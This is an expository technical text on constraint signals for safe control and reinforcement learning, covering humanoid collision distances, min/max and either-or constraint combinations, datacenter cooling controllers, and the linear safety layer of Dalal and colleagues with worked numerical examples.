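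The simplest complete choice is to enclose the whole body in one shape, such as a cylinder, and measure from that. A humanoid with its arms out then needs a very wide cylinder and can't reach into a cupboard, because the cylinder would hit the door frame. Chen and colleagues call such shapes overly conservative for humanoids and enclose each movable part separately instead. If the parts and the obstacles are spheres, the distance between two of them is

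$$d=\lVert p-q\rVert-r_p-r_q$$

where p and q are the centres and r_p and r_q the radii. This already accounts for the size of the body, so the limit only has to cover the margin.

The parts of a robot that a safety constraint should cover can change during a task. *SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid carrying a package to a truck. On the way, the designer can treat the robot as a moving vehicle, but once it starts loading, the constraint has to include its upper body.

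The number of signals grows quickly with this level of detail. Chen and colleagues model the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 independently controlled movements, as 19 collision volumes. More than ten obstacles are nearby at a time, and ten alone make 190 pairs of volume and obstacle. Possible collisions between the robot's hands and its body add more pairs. Chen and colleagues' controller handles more than 200 constraints at once.

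The usual shortcut is to track only the smallest distance between any part of the robot and any obstacle. This works when obstacles are far apart and the controller acts often, because there is time to deal with one hazard before the next. In a cramped space, moving the closest part away from its obstacle may push an elbow into another one, and the signal doesn't include the elbow's distance until the elbow is the part closest to an obstacle.

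Separate signals also have a drawback, because they can conflict. If the robot's wrist is between two facing panels and closer than the limit to both, one signal requires it to move away from the left panel and the other away from the right, which is impossible. The method of Chen and colleagues then relaxes the conflicting constraints as little as possible. This is practical, but it means the limits are no longer guaranteed to hold.

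### One signal per wall, or the minimum over walls?

A controller that must keep its distance from every wall can use the smallest distance as a single quantity. For the one-dimensional ball,

$$\min(x,\,1-x)\ge 0.1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\max(-x,\;x-1)\le -0.1$$

When the sign of the signal is reversed, the minimum becomes a maximum, which is easy to get wrong. If the walls have different margins, the designer subtracts each margin from its distance before taking the minimum. Taking a minimum or maximum also works for quantities other than distance. In the benchmark tasks from *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), a walking robot satisfies its speed constraint when its fastest joint is below a limit shared by all the joints. If the joints had different limits, the designer would have to divide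 each joint's speed by its own limit before taking the maximum.

Joining several signals into one leaves only one signal to predict and one limit to check. This particularly suits the 2018 method, because its short formula for correcting an action assumes that at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues tried joining two walls into one signal in Ball-1D and got results similar to those with separate signals. They call these experiments rudimentary and warn that joining more than a few signals needs careful attention.

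The minimum has a kink where the nearest wall changes, which can make predictions wrong. As the ball moves from 0 to 1, its distance to the nearest wall rises with a slope of +1 until x = 0.5, where the slope is undefined, and then falls with a slope of −1. This is harmless in a wide corridor, because the ball is far from both walls at that point, but it matters near a corner. Suppose the ball in the three-dimensional task is 0.12 from the left wall and 0.11 from the floor, and the next action would move it 0.05 to the left. Because the floor is nearest, a prediction based on the slope of the minimum considers only vertical movement. It gives 0.11 for the next step, so the action is allowed, and the ball ends up 0.07 from the left wall. A separate signal for the left wall would have shown that the action was unsafe.

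Engineers who use barrier functions meet the same problem. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that minima and maxima give functions with kinks, and that a controller which optimises over them directly may make sudden jumps. A common remedy is a smooth substitute for the minimum:

$$d_{\text{soft}}=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_i e^{-\kappa d_i}$$

The smooth value is never larger than the true minimum, and with n walls it is at most ln(n)/κ smaller. A larger κ makes it more accurate but also makes the bend sharper again. With κ = 50 and a ball 0.11 from two walls, the smooth value is about 0.096, so the controller rejects a position that meets both limits. The smoothing thus adds a small extra margin that is largest in the corners.

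### A speed limit that applies only near upright

Keeping clear of every wall is an "and" condition. Other rules contain an "or". Cart-pole is a standard control problem in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged to it, and the controller has to swing the pole up and balance it by pushing the cart. In the benchmark version by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, which reports only whether the rule holds, the pole may swing fast while it is low but must be slow near the top. With θ as the angle from upright and θ̇ as the speed of rotation, the state is acceptable if

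$$|\theta|>\theta_L\quad\text{or}\quad\dot\theta<\dot\theta_V$$

As printed, the rule limits rotation in only one direction, because a large negative θ̇ always passes. The conversion below uses |θ̇|, which fits the stated purpose better, and treats values exactly on the boundary as acceptable.

The first step is to write each part as an excess, a number that is zero or negative when that part is satisfied. The angle part becomes θ_L − |θ| and the speed part |θ̇| − θ̇_V. The rule holds if at least one excess is at most zero, which means the smaller of the two must be at most zero. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) gives the corresponding rules for quantities that are safe when positive, where "and" is a minimum and "or" is a maximum. For excesses, this is reversed. The paper also builds a rule that requires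 at least two of three conditions to hold. For excesses, this means the middle of the three values must be at most zero.

The pole's two excesses have different units, radians and radians per second, so comparing them directly makes little sense. Suppose the limits are 0.2 radians and 1 radian per second, and the pole is at 0.15 radians, turning at 1.1 radians per second. The excesses are 0.05 and 0.1, so the minimum is the angle excess, and a controller that tries to reduce the signal would tip the pole further over. With the pole in the same state but its angle measured in degrees, the angle excess becomes 2.9, the minimum is the speed excess, and the controller would slow the pole down.

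Such mismatches are common in "or" conditions. *Graph-Based Convexification of Nested Signal Temporal Logic Constraints for Trajectory Optimization* (2023) notes that one part may concern a vehicle's position and the other its orientation. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) allows for a scaling function on each constraint before combining them. For the pole, a simple choice is to divide each excess by its own limit:

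$$\bar c(s)=\min\!\left(\frac{\theta_L-|\theta|}{\theta_L},\;\frac{|\dot\theta|-\dot\theta_V}{\dot\theta_V}\right)\le 0$$

| Pole | Angle (rad) | Speed (rad/s) | Angle part | Speed part | Signal | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging low | 2.0 | 5.0 | −9.0 | 4.0 | −9.0 | met |
| Near upright, slow | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.75 | −0.6 | −0.6 | met |
| Near upright, slightly fast | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | broken |
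| Near upright, very fast | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.75 | broken |

Scaling never changes the last column, because dividing by a positive number keeps the sign. It does change how large a violation looks and which part the controller would act on. Instead of the limits, we can divide by how much each quantity can typically change in one step. If that is 0.02 radians for the pole's angle and 0.2 radians per second for its speed, the third row becomes 2.5 and 0.5, roughly the number of steps needed to comply by changing the angle or the speed, respectively. This scale seems more useful for a controller, although it requires some knowledge of the machine.

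Even a well-scaled signal can have the same value at very different speeds, as in the last row. At 0.05 radians, a pole turning at 3 radians per second and one turning at 30 both have a signal of 0.75, because the angle part is the smaller one in both cases. The signal measures how far the pole is from compliance by the nearest route, not how dangerous its motion is. Here the nearest route is to leave the upright zone, which the rule permits but which conflicts with the task's goal.

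Pursuing whichever part of an either-or condition is closest to being satisfied can also fail completely. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) gives the condition "v² ≤ −1 or 3v ≥ 2". No real number satisfies the first part, but any v from 2/3 upwards satisfies the second. At v = 0, the first part is violated by 1 and the second by 2, so taking the minimum selects the impossible part. The slope of that part's violation is zero at v = 0, so a search that follows the slope stops there. Multiplying the violations instead of taking their minimum doesn't solve the problem in general. In the paper's example "v is 1, 2 or 3", the product creates new points between the three answers where a search can get stuck. The paper's remedy is a weight that sets how much each part counts and that the search adjusts along with v.

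In a small problem, a designer can avoid the combined signal and work out each branch separately. Paredes and Hereid do something similar for Digit, where an energy limit can leave two separate intervals in which the foot may land. Their filter moves a proposed foothold to the nearest permitted point in either interval. For the pole, a controller could likewise calculate the smallest push that slows it down and the smallest push that takes it out of the upright zone, then choose between them. If the designer never wants the controller to push the pole out of the upright zone, an "or" is the wrong form. A speed limit that rises with the angle, |θ̇| − V(θ) ≤ 0, still lets the pole swing fast when it is low, and its signal grows with speed near the top.

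## How is temperature used as a safety signal in datacenter cooling?

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. In a typical datacenter they stand in rows of racks, with alternating cold and hot aisles between the rows. Fans draw air from the cold aisle through the servers, which heat it, and into the hot aisle. Air-cooling units (ACUs) collect the hot air, cool it with chilled water and return it to the cold aisle. The water flows back to chillers and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. A controller on each ACU can adjust the airflow by changing the fan speed, and the flow of chilled water by changing how far a valve opens. A controller for the chiller plant sets water temperatures and flows, and switches the plant's equipment on and off.

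The meaning of a temperature limit depends on where the temperature is measured. The servers warm the air by several degrees, so a limit of 25°C in the cold aisle and one of 32°C in the hot aisle may permit much the same conditions. A thermometer at the ACU's outlet measures the supply air before it reaches the racks, so it misses any hot air that leaks back into the cold aisle. Pressure sensors help with this problem, because air flows through the servers in the right direction when the pressure is higher in the cold aisle than in the hot aisle. The corresponding safety signal is the hot-aisle pressure minus the cold-aisle pressure, with an upper limit of zero or slightly below.

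### A learned controller in two working server rooms

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in a commercial datacenter in China. The two test rooms held live servers for a large video-sharing website, so the controller could not learn by trial and error. The team trained it entirely on old logs, recorded at five-minute intervals, with about 180,000 records over 20 months for Room A and 140,000 over 15 months for Room B.

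In those logs, each ACU ran under its own PID controller, a standard feedback rule that adjusts a machine according to the gap between a reading and its target. PID controllers tend to repeat the same few settings, so the logs contain little data on other actions. To deal with this, Zhan and colleagues trained a model of the room's heat flows that links each sensor to nearby sensors and ACUs, and required its predictions forward and backward in time to agree. They also penalised the policy for actions that differed from the logged ones or made those predictions disagree.

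Every five minutes the policy reads about 80 values and sets the fan and valve of each ACU, which makes 22 settings for 11 units. Its reward is

$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-25}\big)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big)$$

where f_m and o_m are the fan speed and valve opening of unit m, T_n is the temperature at cold-aisle sensor n, and L_m is the temperature of the air leaving unit m, with its own threshold ρ_L. The β's are weights, and r₀ is a constant that keeps the reward positive. Fan speed appears cubed because a fan's power grows with the cube of its speed.

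Each cold-aisle reading is a safety signal with a limit of 25°C, but it affects the controller only through the second sum. With temperatures in degrees Celsius, a sensor at 22°C adds 0.05 to that sum, one at 25°C adds 0.69 and one at 28°C adds 3.05. The penalty starts below the limit and grows by roughly 1 per degree above it. A large enough saving in fan power could outweigh the penalty, so the controller is never prohibited from exceeding the limit.

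The software averages the policy's latest output with the previous four and sends the result directly to the ACUs. If the policy responds to a hot aisle by raising a fan command from 40% to 90%, the fan is set to 50% at first and reaches 90% only 20 minutes later. This smoothing protects against abrupt swings but delays an emergency response.

The reported savings of 14–21% are reductions in the ACUs' energy use per unit of server energy. In Room B this ratio fell from 6.04% under PID control to 4.85% when the policy ran every ACU, so the saving equals about 1.2% of the servers' energy. The ratio excludes chillers and pumps. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the valves slightly, which could in principle make the chillers and pumps use more energy. The pumps' frequency and the temperature of the incoming water stayed stable in before-and-after tests, but neither directly measures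 the chillers' electricity use.

The policy could save energy without a hotter room in large part because it ran the fans slower, and a fan running 10% slower uses about 27% less power. In a comparison over two 48-hour periods, the cold aisle was slightly cooler than under PID control. The largest saving, 21%, is less certain than the general result because it comes from comparing a 24-hour run in November with a few hours of PID control in May, at a similar server load but in a different season.

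### What "no violation" was measured against

Zhan and colleagues report no thermal violations in the production rooms, measured against a 25°C cold-aisle threshold that they describe as standard industry practice. This threshold is an operating limit, so exceeding it would not by itself mean that a server had failed. The system records temperatures only at the sensors and every five minutes, so it could miss a hot pocket between sensors or a brief peak between readings.

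The PID controllers also kept temperatures within the limit. In the longest comparison, the policy ran four ACUs in Room B for 14 days, then PID control ran them for the next 14, and the cold aisles stayed below 25°C throughout. This is good evidence that the policy saved energy without making the room unsafe. But the room seems to have spent little time near the limit, so the result provides little evidence about how the policy behaves there.

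Zhan and colleagues tested the limit more strictly on a small testbed with 22 servers and one ACU, where they lowered the threshold to 22°C and measured the share of time steps above it. They ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Two other learning methods, CCA and CQL, cut energy use but controlled the temperature poorly, while the team's own policy had no violations.

They also multiplied the weight on cold-aisle heat by 5 and by 10. Again there were no violations, and energy use changed little. At low load, the ratio of cooling to server energy was 29.7% with the original weight and 31.0% with the largest. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the reward needs little tuning. The results could also mean that the room stayed cool enough for the penalty to be small at every weight tested.

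### Penalties, targets and enforced limits

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu et al., 2018) describes an earlier system at Google, whose controller was given target values for cold-aisle temperature and for the pressure difference between aisles. Every 30 seconds, the controller used a linear model to plan a sequence of fan and valve settings, then applied only the first. The team fitted the model to data from only three hours of random exploration, during which they kept every command within a safe range. They estimated that the approach could save about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor.

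The planner's cost function includes the squared distance from each target, so it penalizes a reading 1°C too cold as much as one 1°C too hot. Hard limits apply only to the fan and valve commands and to how fast they change. To stay below an upper bound with such a controller, an operator has to set the target below that bound by at least the usual tracking error. In 86% of the data from the main test, temperature was within 0.25°C of its target and pressure was within a similarly narrow band.

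In 2024, Meta described a method that handles safety during training, in a simulator. Its datacenters cool with outside air, and the policy sets how much air the supply fans deliver. During training, the system starts from real past conditions, simulates different airflows with a physics-based model, and trains the policy on those with the best reward. The method aims to save energy and water while keeping either the rise in cold-aisle temperature below a threshold or the cold aisle at higher pressure than the hot one. In a pilot that began in 2021, fans used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water. Meta says that the average and maximum cold-aisle temperatures "never went out of spec". Its operating envelope reaches 30°C, five degrees above the limit in Zhan and colleagues' rooms, so the two claims of safety use different standards.

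A controller can also check each action before using it. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, together with the equipment maker Trane. Every five minutes the program generated about 100,000 candidate actions that met 59 constraints on the commands themselves. It then predicted the effect of each on 24 constrained sensor readings, such as water temperatures and flows, and discarded those that failed

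$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

Here μ is the average prediction of several neural networks, σ measures how much they disagree, α sets how cautious the program is, and u is the limit. The program usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, allowing for uncertainty.

This filter relies on accurate predictions. When Luo and colleagues trained networks on logs from the old rule-based controller, the predictions often did not depend on the action, because the action had hardly varied in those logs. A filter built on such a network would either accept every candidate action or reject them all. The team therefore tested whether predictions changed with the action as an engineer would expect, and preferred data collected while the learned controller was running.

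The two live tests each ran for about three months, alternating daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules. The learned controller saved 9% of energy at the university and 13% at the commercial building. Both controllers sometimes violated the constraints, partly because some limits were too tight, and they did so at comparable rates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the tests as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's datacenter cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control.

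*Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that corrects the proposed action instead of choosing one from a list. In the simulated datacenters, the policy proposes a supply-air temperature and an airflow every 15 minutes, and a physics model predicts the resulting temperature in the hot zone. If the predicted temperature exceeds 32°C, the program searches for the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction within the limit. Dalal and colleagues had used the same idea with a linear model.

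The physics matters because the relation between airflow and temperature is curved. In the simplest version of the model, the hot-zone temperature is

$$T_{\text{zone}}=T_{\text{supply}}+\frac{kP}{f}$$

where P is the servers' power, f is the airflow and k is a constant fitted to past data. Suppose the supply air is at 21°C and an airflow of 10 kg/s leads to a rise of 6°C, so the zone is at 27°C. Halving the airflow doubles the rise and takes the zone to 33°C. A linear prediction from the original slope gives only 30°C and would let the action pass.

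Across their simulations, Wang and colleagues found 94.5–99% fewer violations during learning than with a penalty in the reward, and 18–26.6% lower total power use than with conventional control. They first trained the policy to imitate a conventional safe controller, which also reduces violations. Some violations remained, as expected from a model whose average error was just under 0.9°C in its more accurate version. Another version makes the prediction more cautious by assuming that server power will rise as steeply as it ever did in the logs from the same starting level.

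Recent work still relies on weaker forms of constraint. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) covers four chillers that cool nine university buildings, and promotes "hard constraint satisfaction" by giving constraints priority in the reward. A preprint, *A Safety-Aware Direct Control Optimization Method for Industrial Data Center Cooling Systems* (2026), imposes strict limits on machine speeds and on how fast they change. For supply-air temperature, it instead multiplies each candidate's expected energy improvement by the estimated probability that the temperature stays within its limit, for example 22°C. A candidate with an expected improvement of 2 units and a 60% chance of compliance scores 1.2, and ranks above one that is certain to comply but has an expected improvement of only 1. The best reported result is an 11.7% reduction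 in the ratio of total power to server power, in a simulation calibrated to logs from 2022.

| System | Constrained reading | Combination of readings | Limit | Interval | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | cold-aisle temperature, pressure between aisles | median of each local group | unpublished targets | 30 s | cost for missing the target |
| Luo and colleagues | 24 chiller-plant readings | highest or lowest value over a time window | one per constraint | 5 min | filter on predicted violations |
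| Wang and colleagues | hot-zone temperature | each sensor separately, or one value for a well-mixed room | 32°C | 15 min | smallest correction of the action |
| Meta | cold-aisle temperature rise, or pressure between aisles | average and maximum reported | 18–30°C envelope; threshold for the rise unpublished | unpublished | goal during simulated training |
| Zhan and colleagues | cold-aisle temperature, air leaving each ACU | sum of penalties | 25°C in the cold aisle | 5 min | penalty in the reward |
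| *A Safety-Aware Direct Control Optimization Method for Industrial Data Center Cooling Systems* | supply-air temperature | single value | 22°C as an example | 3 min between log entries | weighting by probability of compliance |

### How an average hides a hot spot

A server overheats when the air at its own intake is too hot, whatever the temperature elsewhere in the room. Suppose two cold aisles each have ten sensors and a limit of 25°C. In the first, a blocked vent leaves one sensor at 28°C while the other nine read 22°C. In the second, all ten read 24.5°C.

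| | Room with a hot spot | Evenly warm room |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 22.6°C | 24.5°C |
| Median | 22.0°C | 24.5°C |
| Highest reading | 28.0°C | 24.5°C |
| Sum of penalties, formula of Zhan and colleagues | 3.49 | 4.74 |
| Every sensor within 25°C? | no | yes |

The room with the hot spot looks safer by the average and the median. It also looks safer by the sum of penalties, even though the sum includes the hot sensor, because the other room's ten small penalties for readings just below the limit add up to more than one large penalty. Only the highest reading, or a separate limit for each sensor, detects the violation. The highest reading has the same kink as the distance to the nearest wall.

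Lazic and colleagues used medians because a broken sensor stuck at 40°C would raise the maximum and make the controller cool a room that is already cold. The same sensor would have little effect on the median of five sensors, but so would two sensors that are really hot. Taking medians over small local groups limits this problem, because a large hot area will affect most of the sensors in at least one group.

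Luo and colleagues also avoid averaging over time by predicting the highest value a reading will reach during the look-ahead window when there is an upper limit, and the lowest value when there is a lower limit.

However sensor readings are combined, they don't directly measure the temperature where there is no sensor. The simpler versions of Wang and colleagues' method treat the air in the hall as well mixed, with one temperature everywhere. For rooms where the temperature varies, they built a faster approximation of a detailed airflow simulation and tested it on a simulated hall with 299 servers, nine sensors in the cold aisle and nine in the hot aisle. Its average error was about 0.5°C, and the controller used 14% less power than PID control. The approximation can estimate temperatures between the sensors if the underlying simulation matches the real room.

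### Operator limits and backup controllers

Many operators keep the hot zone well below the temperature the equipment can tolerate. Wang and colleagues use 32°C as the equipment limit and describe 21°C as a typical target. This 11°C gap is a safety margin only if the controller keeps the temperature reasonably close to the target. When they trained a policy with only a penalty for heat, the simulated hall exceeded 32°C more than 1,000 times in 50 days, or in over a fifth of the control periods. Some violations were more than 15°C above the limit, even with the target at 21°C.

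A backup controller can take over when the main one fails, but it has to start early enough. Suppose a server tolerates 32°C and the operator gives the learned controller a limit of 27°C, which makes a margin of 5°C. In the worst case the air warms by 0.3°C per minute. After the backup starts full cooling, the temperature rises by another 1°C before the cold air arrives, and the sensor may read 0.5°C too low. If the system checks the temperature every Δ minutes, the backup must take over at or below

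$$32-0.3\,\Delta-1-0.5$$

| Time between checks | Highest safe takeover temperature |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30.35°C |
| 5 minutes | 29.0°C |
| 15 minutes | 26.0°C |

With five-minute checks, the learned controller can exceed its limit by up to 2°C before the backup intervenes, and the other 3°C allows for the time the backup needs. With 15-minute checks, the backup would have to take over at 26°C, which is below the learned controller's limit, so it would interrupt normal operation. The operator could lower the controller's limit, but checking the temperature more often than the controller acts is probably cheaper.

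One of Wang and colleagues' comparison methods had a backup with no margin. The backup switched to the coldest supply air, 10°C, and the highest airflow only after the hall had passed 32°C, so every intervention followed at least one violation.

In the Trane buildings, the existing management system performed safety checks on each recommended action, could modify it, and could switch back to its own rules. Such a switch takes time to have its full effect, so when Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers, they discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions might still have influenced the plant.

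The datacenter operator in China limited the risk by restricting how many ACUs the policy controlled. At first, it allowed Zhan and colleagues to run only four in each room. The rest stayed under PID control and could have compensated, at least partly, for a bad command. The operator allowed six units after the first results and later all ten or eleven, which left no PID-controlled units to compensate.

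## How is the next value of a safety signal predicted and used to correct an action?

To predict the next reading of a safety signal, Dalal and colleagues add a change to the present reading, and they assume that this change is proportional to the action:

$$\bar c_i(s')\approx\bar c_i(s)+g_i(s)\cdot a$$

The *sensitivity* g_i(s) is a vector with one number for each component of the action. Each number is the predicted change in the signal over one step per unit of that component. The dot product multiplies each number by the matching component of the action and adds the results. A neural network calculates g_i(s) from the state, so the same action can have a large predicted effect in one state and a small one in another. Within a single state, doubling the action doubles the predicted change.

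Suppose a server room has two coolers, and the action a = (a₁, a₂) is how many kilowatts the controller turns each one down from its usual setting. At the usual settings, the temperature stays constant. The room is at 26°C and the limit is 27°C. The sensitivity is (1, 2), so turning the first cooler down by 1 kW warms the room by 1°C in one step, and turning the second down by 1 kW warms it by 2°C. To save electricity, the policy proposes (0.6, 0.7). The predicted reading is 26 + 0.6 + 1.4 = 28°C, which is 1°C above the limit.

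To learn the sensitivity, the designer needs a log D of single steps (s, a, s′). Training adjusts the network's weights w to minimize the sum of squared errors:

$$\min_{w}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in D}\Big(\bar c_i(s')-\bar c_i(s)-g_i(s;w)\cdot a\Big)^2$$

If the logged room temperature rises from 25.0°C to 25.8°C after the action (0.2, 0.2), and the network currently gives a sensitivity of (1, 2), the predicted temperature is 25.6°C. The prediction is 0.2°C too low, so this step adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum of squared errors.

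The model predicts only the signal because the limit applies to nothing else. A server room's state may contain dozens of readings, and a model of the whole next state would have to predict all of them accurately. The designer also doesn't need to know which rule or operator chose the actions in the log. But the model can predict only one step ahead, because predicting a second step would require the sensitivity in the next state, and the model doesn't predict that state.

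Dalal and colleagues first tried a network that took both the state and the action as inputs and could represent nonlinear relations. It corrected unsafe actions, but each correction required a search by gradient descent, which was slow, could end in a solution that was only locally best, and needed a hand-tuned weight for every constraint. The linear model replaces this search with a short formula.

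### The smallest correction that meets the limit

The *safety layer* is a calculation placed after the policy. It takes the proposed action â and finds the closest action whose predicted signal is within the limit:

$$\min_a \tfrac12\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(s)+g(s)\cdot a\le C$$

If â already meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ, which gives ½‖a − â‖² + λ(c̄ + g·a − C), and set the derivative with respect to a to zero. The result is a = â − λg, so the correction always runs along the sensitivity vector. Inserting this into c̄ + g·a = C gives λ. Writing [x]⁺ for the larger of x and 0 covers both cases:

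$$\lambda=\frac{[\,\bar c+g\cdot\hat a-C\,]^+}{g\cdot g},\qquad a^*=\hat a-\lambda g$$

In the server room, the excess is 28 − 27 = 1 and g·g is 1² + 2² = 5, so λ = 0.2. The corrected action is (0.6 − 0.2, 0.7 − 0.4) = (0.4, 0.3), and the new prediction is 26 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 27°C. Other actions also bring the prediction to 27°C, but they are further from the proposal:

| Way of correcting (0.6, 0.7) | Result | Distance from the proposal |
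|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.45 |
| Halve both components | (0.3, 0.35) | 0.46 |
| Change only the second cooler | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.50 |
| Change only the first cooler | (−0.4, 0.7) | 1.00 |

Which action counts as closest depends on the units. If the program measures the second cooler in hundreds of watts, the proposal becomes (0.6, 7) and the sensitivity (1, 0.2). The formula then gives about (−0.36, 6.81), which runs the first cooler above its usual setting and barely changes the second. Both corrections lead to 27°C. A designer therefore has to scale the components so that a one-unit change in any of them is about equally undesirable.

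The formula also ignores the equipment's range. Suppose a fault has heated the room to 29.8°C, and neither cooler can run more than 1 kW above its usual setting. For the same proposal, the formula gives (−0.36, −1.22). The second cooler can only reach −1, so the room ends at 27.44°C. The action (−0.8, −1) is within range and would bring the room to 27°C, but finding it requires adding the equipment's range as further constraints.

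### A room that warms by itself

The 2018 model has no term for *drift*, the change in the signal when the action is zero, so with a = 0 it always predicts that the next reading will equal the present one. That prediction was correct for the room with two coolers only because zero stood for the settings that keep the temperature constant. If the servers start to work harder and the room warms by 0.5°C per step at those settings, the corrected action (0.4, 0.3) leads to 27.5°C, while the layer still predicts 27°C.

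The error can be far larger when an action of zero means "off". In the earlier example with a single cooler, the hardware warmed the room by 2°C per step. If the cooler is switched off at 26.5°C, a model with the correct sensitivity but no drift would predict that the room stays at 26.5°C, but it would reach 28.5°C one step later.

The repair is a second learned term, b_i(s), which depends on the state but not on the action:

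$$\bar c_i(s')\approx\bar c_i(s)+b_i(s)+g_i(s)\cdot a$$

The designer can train b_i and g_i together on the same logs with the same squared error. The only change to the correction formula is that b_i is added to the excess. In the warming room, the excess becomes 26 + 0.5 + 2 − 27 = 1.5, so λ = 0.3 and the corrected action is (0.3, 0.1). The room then ends at 26 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 27°C.

Later methods include such a term. In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) limit the tilt of a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Their prediction is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the motors' torque and a part proportional to it, which they calculate from the equations of motion. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes an earlier method that starts from a known model of the system and learns what the model leaves out, including disturbances, as a function of the state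 alone.

Another approach cancels the drift with a separate control command. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates why this helps by plotting each constraint's rate of change against the action. The plot is a straight line, and drift shifts it so that it no longer passes through zero. After the cancellation, the sign of the rate shows whether an action moves the system towards the limit or away from it, and the method ignores the constraints that the action moves away from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) cancels only drift that pushes towards the limit. Cancelling helpful drift as well would use control effort to keep the system near its limit.

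### The 2018 experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks, Ball-1D, Ball-3D, Spaceship-Corridor and Spaceship-Arena, in which an object has to reach a target without touching the surrounding walls. A network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, trained on the 1,000 random-action episodes for each task, was enough to estimate the sensitivity. They then trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm in which one network outputs the action directly and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow.

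They compared DDPG alone, DDPG with the safety layer, and DDPG with a penalty in the reward for coming too close to a wall. The penalty was 1 in the Ball tasks and 1,000 in the Spaceship tasks, to match the scale of the rewards. It applied within a set distance of the wall, and they tried six distances from 0.08 to 0.23. They repeated each run with ten random seeds. They ran an evaluation episode after every training episode and counted how many evaluation episodes ended in a violation.

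No episode ended in a violation with the safety layer, in any task or with any seed. With penalties, a significant share of episodes did at all six distances. The best distance differed from task to task with no clear pattern, so a designer would have to search for it by letting the system break its limits. The experiments varied only the distance at which the penalty applied, so they don't show how a larger or smaller penalty would have done.

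The layer also made learning faster. In Ball-1D, DDPG reached a reasonable reward without the layer, but in Ball-3D it did so only with some seeds. In the Spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target, and the penalties made the results worse. The rules of the tasks explain much of this. The ship earns 1,000 points at the target and nothing elsewhere, and a collision ends the episode, so a ship that keeps crashing rarely finds the target. The layer keeps the ship flying until it gets there. If the task continued after a violation, the layer would probably speed up learning less.

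The counts come from evaluation episodes, and a learner's behaviour can be more erratic during training. DDPG normally adds random noise to its actions to explore. This noise must be added before the correction, since noise added afterwards could push a corrected action back over the limit.

The missing drift term mattered little in the Ball tasks, where the action sets the ball's velocity and a ball with zero velocity stays still. A spaceship keeps moving when its thrusters are off, so its distance from the wall changes even without thrust. The layer still prevented every collision, probably because of the margin. Thrust barely changes the ship's position within one step, so the sensitivity is small. The formula divides by the square of the sensitivity, so even a slight excess produces a very strong thrust. The layer may therefore have worked like an emergency brake, applying strong thrust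 once the ship reached the edge of the margin.

The model with the lowest prediction error, which is the one usually chosen, does not always give the best safety layer. When Dalal and colleagues generated the log by drawing one random action per episode and holding it throughout, the network predicted the signal more accurately than when they drew a new random action at every step, but the resulting safety layer performed worse. They attribute this to the lack of exploration in the log.

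Suppose, for example, that in one state the room warms by 0.5°C unaided and by another 1°C per unit of action, and that the log contains only the action 1 in that state. The recorded rise is always 1.5°C, so a model without a drift term fits it perfectly with a sensitivity of 1.5. If the layer then reduces the action to 0.4, the model predicts a rise of 0.6°C, but the real rise is 0.9°C. The error can't be detected from the log because no other action was recorded in that state. Adding a drift term alone doesn't fix this, because a drift of 1.5 and a sensitivity of zero fit the same log equally well. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with their logs of chiller plants.

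A better test of a safety layer's model is therefore to change the action in a given state and compare the measured change in the signal with the predicted one. On real equipment, the operator has to vary the action deliberately, but can keep the changes small and make them while the signal is far from its limit.

### When the effect of an action is not a straight line

Zhao and colleagues object in their survey that the closed-form correction assumes linearized dynamics and a safe set of actions that is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. They say neither assumption holds for most real systems.

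The first assumption is fairly mild because the model has to be linear only in the action, and the network can represent any curved dependence on the state. Over a short step, a machine's response is often nearly proportional to the force or torque applied. The linear approximation is less accurate over longer steps and for other kinds of equipment, such as datacenter cooling, where the relation between airflow and temperature is curved. A designer can keep the linear error small by shortening the step or limiting how much the action can change at once.

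The shape of the safe set is a more serious problem. If a car has an obstacle straight ahead and must steer at least 10° to the left or right to avoid it, the safe set has two separate parts, which no single flat boundary can describe. When the obstacle is exactly in the middle, a small turn to either side helps equally little, so the sensitivity is close to zero. Because the formula divides by the sensitivity, a sensitivity of 0.01 and an excess of 1 give a change of 100 units.

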